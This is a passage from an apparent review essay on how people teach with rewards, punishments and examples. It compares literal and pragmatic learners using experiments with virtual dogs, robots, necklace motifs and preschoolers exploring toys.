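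These coefficients are in log-odds, and their size depends on how the researchers coded the six groups, so 0.40 does not translate directly into a success rate. But it is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, and the advantage in that experiment grew by 0.11 a day. That adds about 1.0 over the nine days after the first, so the advantage was much larger than 0.40 by the end of training.

Among the reward maximisers, a learner with a correct map is better at finding rewards than one that relies on trial and error, yet people had less success teaching it in all three experiments. Optimism also helps a learner find the most rewarding behaviour, but people had less success with optimistic dogs than with neutral ones. The learners that were worst at maximising reward did best at the task because they got stuck in a habit that happened to include entering the house. Ho and colleagues conclude that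 the principle of reward maximisation does not guide how people teach.

This pattern is weaker for the child. In that experiment, the neutral learners did worse than the optimistic ones at first but improved faster. The disadvantage of planning with a map also shrank by 0.13 a day. If the coefficient of −0.79 describes the start of training, the planners would have caught up after about six days. The evidence that better reward maximisers are harder to train therefore comes mostly from the two experiments with dogs.

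### Teachers who kept paying for the wrong thing

A participant who saw the dog pacing could have stopped rewarding the steps along the path or punished the backward steps more harshly. Ho and colleagues looked for the first change by comparing the rewards for the three correct steps before the final one. In Experiment 3a, the estimated difference between action-signalling and reward-maximising learners was about 0.002 (standard error 0.010) on a scale from −1 to +1. Participants gave slightly more to the learners that planned with a map, which were best at exploiting the rewards. In 3b, they gave reward maximisers slightly higher rewards for the steps nearest the house. In 3c, there was no detectable difference between the groups.

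Someone who uses praise to mean "that was right" has no obvious reason not to praise a correct step, even if the dog then turns round. But participants may also have had too little time to work out what was wrong. They could give at most 100 responses, over ten days of up to ten steps each. A dog pacing outside a door also looks much like one that has not yet understood the last step, so it would be natural to keep encouraging it.

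The earlier experiments in the same paper help here because they measured people's feedback without any learner to diagnose. In Experiment 1a, 39 people each watched 24 dogs take a single step and responded to each. Ho and colleagues looked in the responses for positive reward cycles, in which a dog would gain overall by going round in a loop. To avoid assuming that two scoldings cancel out two praises, they asked participants what a dog would prefer. Of the 39, 25 thought it would rather have two scoldings followed by two praises than nothing, and 35 thought so when there were four praises. Based on such answers, 36 of the 39 had given feedback that contained a positive reward cycle.

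Experiment 1b tested whether people use praise as a signal but biscuits as an incentive. Of 80 more participants, half could shock, tap, rub or feed the dog, and the other half could only scold or praise it with varying intensity. In the first group, 36 of the 40 people gave feedback that contained positive reward cycles, as did 35 of the 40 in the second.

People do reduce their rewards as a dog improves, which is harder to explain if they simply reward whatever is right. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a dog that, unknown to them, followed a script. It improved over five days, performed perfectly for two, and then walked a six-step loop up the path and back through the garden. The loop earned it 0.67 on average. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues on the same 37 people, reports that 24 of them gave the dog a net reward for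 the loop. In Experiment 2b, 41 people saw seven perfect days before the loop, which then earned the dog only 0.19, not reliably different from zero. Rewards for correct steps along the path had fallen steadily but were still well above zero.

With enough time, teachers may remove the largest loop, although Ho and colleagues point out that other loops could still have given the dog a net reward. The action-signalling model does not explain why the rewards fell. A pedagogic teacher might lower them because the dog learns almost nothing from praise for a step it always gets right. A teacher who was trying to wean the dog off treats, or who was getting bored, would also lower them.

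Experiment 2 is also relevant to the planning models, which require the teacher to know roughly what the learner will do next. Participants rated the dog's ability after each day, and in 2a their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with how reliably the script chose the right step. Participants were less accurate about how much the dog had improved since the day before, with an average correlation of 0.44. The conference paper gives 0.85 for improvement, so the figure seems to depend on the analysis. People can apparently keep track of a single dog in a small yard, at least when it improves in a fairly orderly way.

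### More than one way of signalling

Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 participants in Experiment 1a by their responses. Fifteen gave the kind of feedback that an action-signalling learner expects. Another 16 used "state training", which neither model had predicted. They rewarded almost any step onto the path and punished almost any step onto a flowerbed, so they praised a dog for staying on the path even when it was walking away from the house. Misunderstanding does not explain most of this state training, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when they described the task. The remaining eight participants fell into small groups.

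State training counts strongly against the incentive account, because it rewards a dog for walking back and forth. But it would also mislead an action-signalling learner. If Fido steps back down the path and his owner praises him for being on it, he concludes that stepping back is correct on that tile and does it again. The action-signalling learners in Experiment 3 mostly reached the house, so their teachers probably distinguished between forward and backward steps more often than the people in Experiment 1a did. These teachers were training one dog over several days, and may have become stricter once it knew to keep off the flowers. Ho and colleagues suggest that state trainers may be teaching an easier policy first, or may expect the dog to think in terms of "path" and "garden". In the second case, the learner needs a different feedback model.

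People also differ in what they mean by silence. Loftin and colleagues sorted 227 training sessions from two online studies by how often the trainer responded to right and wrong actions.

| Trainer's habit | Responds to most right actions | Responds to most wrong actions | Sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Yes | No | 125 |
| Balanced | Yes | Yes | 93 |
| Punishment-focused | No | Yes | 6 |
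| Inactive | No | No | 3 |

In 55% of the sessions, silence was more likely to follow a mistake than a correct action. This supports treating silence as evidence, but the categories are coarse. A trainer who responded to 55% of right actions and 45% of wrong ones would count as reward-focused, though her silence would be only weak evidence of a mistake.

In Experiment 1a, by contrast, people used punishments about as much as rewards, and only 10.5% of their responses were close to "doing nothing". This difference may arise because participants in that experiment had to choose a response before they could continue, whereas Loftin and colleagues' trainers didn't have to respond. If so, how often people stay silent depends partly on how much effort a response takes, and a learner can't carry over its estimate of that rate from one setting to another.

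Loftin and colleagues found that, with these human trainers, SABL and I-SABL learned faster and needed less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as a number to maximise. The task had no loops, so this evidence for the communicative account does not depend on people failing to notice a pacing dog. But part of the advantage may come from how the two algorithms handled silence.

Human feedback is also noisy. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023), 90 people evaluated a robot reaching for and pressing a button. Their feedback was inconsistent whether they chose between good and bad or used a longer scale, even though the task was very easy to judge. The paper still argues that the longer scale can improve learning if the algorithm handles it properly. Such inconsistency is a good reason to include an error rate in the feedback model, as SABL does.

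The timing of feedback can also be a problem. Loftin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rewarded an agent in anticipation of a good action rather than in response to one. A learner that credits such a reward to its last step will draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible teacher's feedback.

### Do teachers predict what the learner will conclude?

None of these results shows that teachers reason recursively. A person can reward right steps and punish wrong ones without considering what the dog will infer, and the action-signalling learner assumes only that the teacher rewards and punishes in this way. A teacher's success in training such a learner also doesn't show whether they had a literal or a pragmatic learner in mind, because both can draw the same conclusions from full rewards and punishments.

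Some evidence suggests that people don't choose feedback by predicting what the learner will conclude from it. A teacher who predicted the dog's conclusions should have noticed when the predictions kept failing, but participants in Experiment 3 hardly changed their rewards. Loftin and colleagues also cite research in which people gave much the same feedback whether they thought an agent could learn or was giving a fixed performance, although a pedagogic teacher would have no reason to give feedback to an agent that can't learn.

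But people do seem to care whether the recipient understands a punishment. Ho and colleagues discuss experiments in which participants who punished someone for wronging them were satisfied only if the offender signalled that he had understood the punishment as a message. The participants were taking revenge rather than teaching, and wanting to be understood is different from choosing a punishment by predicting how the other person will interpret it. Still, the result is hard to explain if punishment is only meant to make the offence unprofitable.

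Another approach is to build a learner that assumes its teacher plans ahead and see whether it does better with real people. Peltola and colleagues tried this with their bandit learner and ten human teachers. From their simulations and this study, they conclude that learning improves when the learner has a model of the teacher. Of the human trials discussed here, this one comes closest to testing a pragmatic learner on evaluative feedback, because the teachers could only respond to the learner's choices. But ten people is a very small sample, and the benefit doesn't prove that they were planning. Someone who answers "yes" to a word because it is closer to the target than the last one would give similar responses without thinking about what the learner will ask next.

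Yuan and colleagues ran a slightly larger trial with 20 university students. Each student taught five maps of 25 tiles, coloured to show which tiles were good, bad or neutral. On every turn, the computer drew arrows on ten random tiles, and the student picked the arrow that would most help the learner. They taught each map twice, once to a literal learner and once to one that compared the chosen arrow with the nine others. The screen always showed the learner's current beliefs about the tiles.

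The pragmatic learner ended with more accurate beliefs about the rewards, a policy closer to the right one and a higher total reward. All three differences were significant at the 1% level. It learned less from the students than from a simulated teacher, which is expected because its model of the teacher came from the simulation. When the computer picked arrows at random, the pragmatic learner had no advantage and its results varied much more. This suggests that larger steps alone don't explain its advantage with the students.

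The students' choices contained information that the literal learner missed. But the students could see the learner's mistakes on the screen, so they could have picked an arrow near the worst mistake without predicting how the learner would update its beliefs. They were also choosing examples rather than giving feedback, which is harder in one respect because the teacher can't choose which tile to comment on.

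### Necklaces with a hidden pattern

An experiment that tests whether teachers predict a learner's conclusions has to compare that account with simpler ones. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for teaching by example in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*. They asked 151 people to teach an apprentice what kind of necklace sells in each of 18 villages. Every village had three favourite motifs, each a sequence of two or three green or orange beads. The teacher had to design one ten-bead necklace that contained all three motifs, and a learner would later try to work out the motifs from it.

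Many necklaces satisfy this requirement, but some are much more ambiguous than others. For example, if the motifs are 000, 11 and 001, where 0 and 1 are the colours, the necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three. The first is also consistent with 13 wrong sets of motifs, and the second with 46. A teacher who anticipates the learner's confusion should prefer the first.

Ham and colleagues compared several models of how people chose necklaces. In the baseline, the teacher picks any valid necklace at random. In *pedagogical sampling*, she favours necklaces that would lead the learner to the right motifs, as in Shafto and colleagues' equations, with the strength of this preference fitted to each person. In two further models, she follows a rule of thumb that ignores the learner's beliefs, favouring either simple necklaces or necklaces that set out the motifs one after another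 from the left.

Pedagogical sampling described people better than the random baseline, and the estimated probability that it was the more common of the two in the population was 1.000. It also did better than the rule of favouring simplicity. The best model combined pedagogical sampling with the left-to-right preference, and it did better than the left-to-right rule alone. People apparently considered what the learner might conclude and also expected the learner to read the necklace from left to right.

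This is better evidence for pedagogic teachers than any of the feedback experiments, but we can learn little from it about recursion depth. Ham and colleagues repeated the reasoning until the numbers stopped changing, and did not compare this with a teacher who stops after one round. A teacher who only considered a literal learner would very likely prefer the less ambiguous necklace too. People also had time to compose their necklaces bead by bead, whereas a dog owner has a second or two to choose from a handful of responses. She may fall back on a fixed rule even if she could reason about the dog's conclusions given more time.

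### What learners did with the lessons

In a second experiment, 295 people tried to recover the motifs from necklaces made by either human teachers, the pedagogical model or the random baseline, without knowing the source of each. They identified the most motifs from the human necklaces and the fewest from the random ones. When they made new necklaces, the human examples helped again, but those from the pedagogical model were not detectably better than random ones.

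The learners themselves showed little sign of being pragmatic here. On average they found 0.99 of the three motifs, whereas a simulated learner that assumed the teacher chose randomly among valid necklaces found 1.17. Inattention may partly explain this, because in 30% of trials people reported motifs that did not fit the necklace they saw. But a learner can benefit from a considerate teacher without reasoning about her, since a less ambiguous example is easier for a literal learner too.

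The experiments by Ho and colleagues didn't test how people or animals interpret evaluative feedback, because all the learners were programs. Ho and colleagues argue indirectly that children and dogs probably interpret it as communication, since people give feedback that would lead a reward maximiser astray, and children and dogs are good at maximising rewards. The argument assumes that human teaching by reward and punishment is at least somewhat effective.

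The argument is plausible, but it assumes that everyday lessons contain the kind of loop that trapped the virtual dogs, and many do not. A child who gets a sticker for using the toilet is learning something close to a single action, and both kinds of learner respond to such lessons in the same way. Parents can also explain what they want, or lead the child to the bathroom door. Ho and colleagues therefore ask whether parents create positive reward cycles at home, and whether their children learn to exploit them.

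## What happens when the learner is wrong about the teacher?

Suppose Fido's owner says "good" after every step that isn't wrong, even the best one. In the earlier mild-praise example, a literal Fido who heard "good" believed with probability 1/2 that his step was the best one. A pragmatic Fido believed it with probability only 1/4, because he thought she would probably have said "great" about the best step. With this owner, the literal Fido's 1/2 is correct.

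More feedback makes the error worse. The pragmatic learner's feedback model treats "good" as three times as likely after an acceptable step as after the best one. If he takes the same step three times, hears "good" each time and counts each as separate evidence, his belief that the step is best falls to 1/28, or less than 4%. The literal learner's belief stays at 1/2. A false model of the teacher does the pragmatic learner more harm because he draws stronger conclusions from the same words.

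### Four pairings of teacher and learner

How much harm this error does depends on what Fido does next. Suppose he can either keep his step or look for a better one. The best step is worth 1 to both him and his teacher, and an acceptable step is worth 0. Looking always leads him to the best step but subtracts 0.6 from the payoff, which leaves 0.4. He should therefore keep a step only if he believes the probability that it is the best one is above 0.4. After "good", the literal Fido keeps his step, while the pragmatic Fido looks for a better one.

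The table gives the average result when half the steps are best and half are acceptable. The pedagogic owner says "great" after two-thirds of the best steps, as in the earlier model.

| Owner | Literal Fido | Pragmatic Fido |
|---|---|---|
| Says "good" indiscriminately | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Pedagogic | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that such results follow a fixed order in any game where teacher and learner share one payoff. They write about a human H and a robot R. The literal human H₀ simply pursues the task, and the literal robot R₀ responds to her as well as possible. The pedagogic human H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot as H₀ does. The pragmatic robot R₁ responds as well as possible to H₁. If U is the shared payoff, then

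U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to H₁, the second because H₁ improves on H₀, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The ranking holds even if the human is quite irrational, as long as her pedagogic behaviour is no worse than her literal behaviour. It also holds between any two neighbouring levels of recursion.

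A literal learner with a pedagogic teacher therefore never does worse than a pragmatic learner with a literal teacher. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal assumption may be safer. They are right if the designer wants to avoid the worst case, because the literal Fido always averages at least 0.5, while the pragmatic Fido can average 0.4.

But the theorem doesn't establish which learner does better on average, because the two mismatched pairings have different teachers as well as different learners. In the table, being pragmatic gains 0.1 with a pedagogic owner and loses 0.1 with an indiscriminate one, so a pragmatic learner does better on average if more than half of owners are pedagogic. If looking subtracts 0.55 instead of 0.6, the gain is about 0.13 and the loss 0.05, and the share needed falls to just over a quarter.

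### When people really are teaching

Milli and Dragan also tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people, which Ho and colleagues had collected for a 2016 paper. Each person walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. The other tiles came in three colours, each of which was either safe or took away 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group earned money only for their own points. People in the other group knew they would also earn money for the points of a learner who would watch their walk and then cross a different grid. These teachers were more likely than the first group to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

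The robots had to identify the reward function from people's demonstrations. The literal robot assumed that people favoured actions that led to more points. The pragmatic robot assumed that people also valued raising a literal robot's belief in the correct reward function. The pragmatic robot used the settings that had best matched these demonstrations in earlier work.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just collecting points than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Unexpectedly, the pragmatic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when both learned from people who were teaching, although this difference was not significant. It did better than the literal robot with simulated pedagogic humans, so the problem was how real people differed from the model.

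Part of the explanation is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the teachers. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pragmatic robot's accuracy dropped by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in some unidentified way.

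The pragmatic robot did no better when it was given a mixture of the two models, even though the mixture described the teachers far better than either model alone. Milli and Dragan point out that a model can be better for predicting what a teacher does but worse for inferring what she wants. Their numerical example can be adapted to feedback. Suppose Fido has taken three right steps and six wrong ones. His owner gave him a biscuit for two of the right steps and was silent after the third. She scolded him for four of the wrong steps and was silent after the other two. Under model A, she is silent after a third of right steps and a third of wrong ones, which matches the record exactly. Under model B, she is silent after a third of right steps and two-thirds of wrong ones.

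If Fido thinks each step is equally likely to be right or wrong, silence gives him no information under model A. He assigns the truth a probability of 1/2 for each of the three silences, or 1/8 for all three together. Under model B, silence suggests a mistake, and the combined probability is higher, at 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. Model B is the worse model, but it does better here because it compensates for Fido's even prior, which is off because he was wrong twice as often as he was right. If he corrects the prior, model A does better again. So a learner that makes bad inferences may need to correct its prior and not its model of the teacher.

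This experiment used demonstrations, but reasoning about a teacher can still help, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' trial, where students taught a pragmatic learner better than a literal one. Those students could see the learner's beliefs and correct a bad conclusion on the next turn, whereas the people on the coloured grid never saw what a robot inferred from their walk. This may be why the results differ, but nobody has tested it.

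### A teacher who picks at random

When a computer picked the arrows at random, the pragmatic learner had no advantage and its results varied much more. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to over-interpretation, meaning that the learner treated the random choices as deliberate.

The earlier example with a single unknown number shows how this happens. A pragmatic learner with β at 100 moved from 0 to 0.61, towards the true value of 1, when the teacher chose x = 1 over x = 0.5. If the teacher shows it x = 0.5 instead, the learner assumes that she had a reason to reject x = 1 and moves to −0.50, away from the target. A literal learner moves to 0.10 or 0.03, depending on the example. If the teacher picks the example by tossing a coin, the two learners average almost the same after one lesson, 0.05 for the pragmatic learner and 0.06 for the literal one. But the pragmatic learner's two possible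 results are about fifteen times as far apart, and an owner training one dog gets one of those results, not the average.

### Teachers who are mistaken about the task

An owner who can't tell the best step from an acceptable one will say "good" about both, and a pragmatic Fido will misread her as he did at the start of this section. He can avoid this by taking into account what she knows.

People judge teachers by inferring how much they value being useful to the learner. In *Not by number alone*, Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues showed 1,024 adults a cartoon in which a man discovers some or all of a gadget's four functions and then demonstrates some or all of those he knows. In their model, a teacher chooses demonstrations by softmax, weighing their usefulness to the learner against the effort of giving them. An observer uses Bayes' rule to infer how much weight the teacher puts on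 usefulness, and the model treats this weight as the teacher's quality.

As the model predicts, people rated a man who demonstrated two functions more highly if he knew only those two than if he knew all four. The model, which had two adjustable parameters, accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings across 15 versions of the story. But the cartoon told people what the man knew, which a learner rarely finds out. The man was also never wrong about what he knew. An owner who confidently praises the wrong turning sounds just like one who is right, so Fido can only detect her mistake if he has other evidence about the route.

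### Teachers who misjudge the learner

A pedagogic owner chooses her words based on what she thinks Fido already believes, which she may misjudge. Suppose she thinks he is already 90% sure that his step was the best one, when he thinks it equally likely to be best or acceptable. She will then be less inclined to say "great", so on hearing "good" he should put the probability that his step was best at 0.32. If he assumes that she has judged him correctly, he will put it at 0.25. This error does less damage than mistaking a habitual "good" for a considered one.

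Praise may also lead a misjudged learner to draw conclusions about itself. Meyer argued in 1982 that praise and blame reveal how able the evaluator thinks someone is. Kaspar and Stelz (2013), in *The Paradoxical Effect of Praise and Blame*, describe the usual experiment. Two students pass an easy test, and the teacher praises only one. Both then fail a hard test, and the teacher blames only the other. In a review of several such studies, an average of 64% of participants concluded that the teacher thought the blamed student was more able.

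There are three main explanations of this effect. One is that people take praise as a sign of effort, and infer that a student who had to work harder for the same result is less able. Another relies on Grice's theory of conversation. If a cooperative teacher treats identical results differently, she must mean something by it, and the listener works out what. The third, from Hofer, is that teachers praise results that exceed their expectations and blame results that fall short. Hofer found the effect even after telling participants that both students had tried equally hard, which counts against the first explanation.

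The Gricean explanation is the closest to a pragmatic learner, but only one experiment compared it directly with the effort explanation. That experiment supported only the effort explanation, though defenders of the Gricean explanation disputed its method. So the paradox is good evidence that people infer a teacher's beliefs from her feedback, but weak evidence that they think she chose the feedback to communicate those beliefs.

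Hofer's explanation closely resembles Jeon and colleagues' model of praise as a comparison. Suppose a father praises his daughter for sharing a crayon. She thinks it equally likely that he expected her to share, which is worth 1 to him, or to refuse, which is worth 0. With k at 5, his praise raises the probability that he expected a refusal from 50% to 67%. He meant to tell her that sharing is right, but she infers that he probably expected her to be selfish. Children under nine do not show the paradoxical effect, so the same praise may encourage a six-year-old but insult an older child.

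### Teachers with other aims

Some feedback isn't meant to teach. In *Performance Attributional Effects on Feedback from Superiors*, Ilgen reports that supervisors who had to give feedback to poor performers made it more positive than the work deserved, most of all when they blamed the poor work on a lack of ability. The supervisors may have wanted to be kind or to avoid an argument.

Literal learners can also be wrong about the teacher. Suppose Fido's owner says "good" after every best or acceptable step, but also after half of the wrong ones, to encourage him. If a third of his steps are wrong, there is a 20% chance that a step she calls "good" was wrong. The literal Fido and the pragmatic Fido both put this chance at zero because they assume that what she says is true. Milli and Dragan's ranking covers only two kinds of human, so it may not hold for this owner.

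A learner can respond to praise by considering why the teacher gave it. *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation* (2002), a review of research on praise, argues against treating praise simply as reinforcement and says its benefits depend partly on whether the child thinks it is sincere. But to judge sincerity, a child needs evidence apart from the praise, such as how the teacher responds to work the child knows is bad.

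### When trust ends exploration

A learner can also trust a teacher so much that it stops looking for anything the teacher hasn't shown it. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave 85 preschoolers a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show them a reversed reflection of their face. As with Tim's toy earlier, a lesson that covers only the squeak should suggest that there is nothing else to find.

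An adult taught one group of children how to make the toy squeak. A second group got the same lesson, but the adult broke off immediately afterwards to do something else. A third group saw an adult apparently discover the squeak by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

| What the child saw | Seconds of play | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
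|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson | 119 | 4.00 | 0.72 |
| An interrupted lesson | 180 | 5.30 | 1.30 |
| An accidental discovery | 133 | 5.90 | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 206 | 6.15 | 1.15 |

On each measure, the children who had a full lesson differed significantly from the other three groups combined. They were wrong about the toy because they mistakenly trusted the teacher, who had deliberately hidden three of its functions. But children were not simply obedient, since those who had reason to think the adult was ignorant, or had not finished, explored about as widely as those who saw no demonstration.

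A second experiment, with 64 children, tested whether children also consider who a lesson is for. Those who overheard an adult teach the squeak to another child found 0.75 other functions on average, not many more than the 0.50 found by children who were taught directly. Those who overheard the same lesson given to their own parent found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues suggest that children expect another child to know about as much as they do, so a lesson that is incomplete for one would be incomplete for the other. The researchers can't rule out that children paid less attention when the pupil was a parent, although both groups learned the squeak equally well.

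A child who wrongly assumes the teacher has shown her everything tends to stay wrong, because she stops exploring and won't find what the teacher left out. This error might be especially serious with evaluative feedback, since a teacher can comment only on what the learner tries. However, praise for a child's own discovery need not discourage exploration. A pragmatic learner should infer less from praise than from a demonstration, because the adult chose only how to respond to the child's action.

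Zsoldos and Király (2025) provide some evidence for this in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*. They gave 148 preschoolers in Hungary another toy with four functions. In one condition, an adult demonstrated a function and said, "This is how this toy can be played with!" In another, the adult waited until the child discovered a function and then said, "Super!", followed by the same sentence. Children tried 4.4 kinds of action on average after the demonstration and 5.8 after the praise. In two comparison conditions, they tried 6.2 when the adult broke off after a demonstration and 6.1 when the adult said only "Super" after a discovery. Only the children who had the full demonstration explored significantly less than those who played without any intervention.

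Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing evaluative feedback, but it has several weaknesses. The comparison group also heard "Super", so the experiment tests the sentence about how to play more than praise. The researchers replaced ten children who didn't explore or couldn't find a function, which may have left more adventurous children in the two discovery conditions. The number of functions found showed a similar pattern, but the main comparison on that measure was not significant after the researchers corrected for making two comparisons.

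### What might protect the learner

Fido can try to work out what kind of owner he has. If he thinks she is equally likely to be pedagogic or indiscriminate, then after hearing "good" he should put the probability that his step was the best one at 0.4. Suppose he hears "good" after three steps that he already knows were best. An indiscriminate owner would always say this, and a pedagogic one only a third of the time, so he can be 96% sure that she is indiscriminate. After the next "good", he should put the probability that his step was best at 0.49, which is almost correct.

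Researchers have tested versions of this remedy with evaluative feedback. Peltola and colleagues designed a learner for two kinds of teacher, and it did well with both, but the teachers were simulated. The I-SABL algorithm inferred people's habits of withholding feedback, which helped it late in training, although it did not model whether people were reasoning about what it would infer. Both methods require the list of possible teachers to include one close to the real teacher. Milli and Dragan's mixed model shows that even a plausible list may not be enough.

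Another option is to give less weight to what the teacher might have meant. If Fido takes the square root of the 3-to-1 ratio that he reads into "good", his belief in "best" is 0.37. That is too low if his owner is indiscriminate and too high if she is pedagogic, but either error is smaller than if he had fully assumed the wrong kind of teacher. Yuan and colleagues did something similar in one image-classification task by gradually reducing β. Teacher and learner described the images differently, so the learner's guesses about the teacher's choices could become less reliable during training. Their tests used examples, though, and none of the studies discussed here has tested discounting as a remedy with people who give rewards and punishments.

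Milli and Dragan suggest helping the human to teach better instead, perhaps by building simpler robots. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) have the learner show what it believes. When a teacher picks up an object to demonstrate where it belongs, the robot looks towards the bin where it expects the object to go, more slowly if it is less sure. In simulations, this feedback helped the teacher choose better examples only when the teacher had been wrong about the learner's initial beliefs. When the robot lacked a concept the task required, the feedback at least showed the teacher that further lessons were useless. In studies with people, it could improve both the teachers' understanding of what the learner knew and the learner's accuracy.

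These people gave demonstrations, but Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Thomaz and Breazeal in which people gave evaluative feedback. When the learner used its gaze to show what it was about to do, people gave it more informative rewards, which helped it learn faster. This corrects the teacher's beliefs about the learner, but the learner may still be wrong about the teacher.

A learner can correct a wrong assumption about the teacher by asking, or the teacher can volunteer an explanation. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit Facilitates the Human Capacity* notes that teachers can use language to tell children how closely to follow a lesson. Children copy a pointless action more faithfully if an adult introduces it with "this is how we do it" than with "this is how she always does it". This evidence comes from demonstrations, and Van Arkel and colleagues studied requests for clarification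 in conversation, so neither directly concerns evaluative feedback. A teacher can remove most of the ambiguity in her praise by telling a child "I say 'good' to everyone", but a dog owner has to show this through her behavior.
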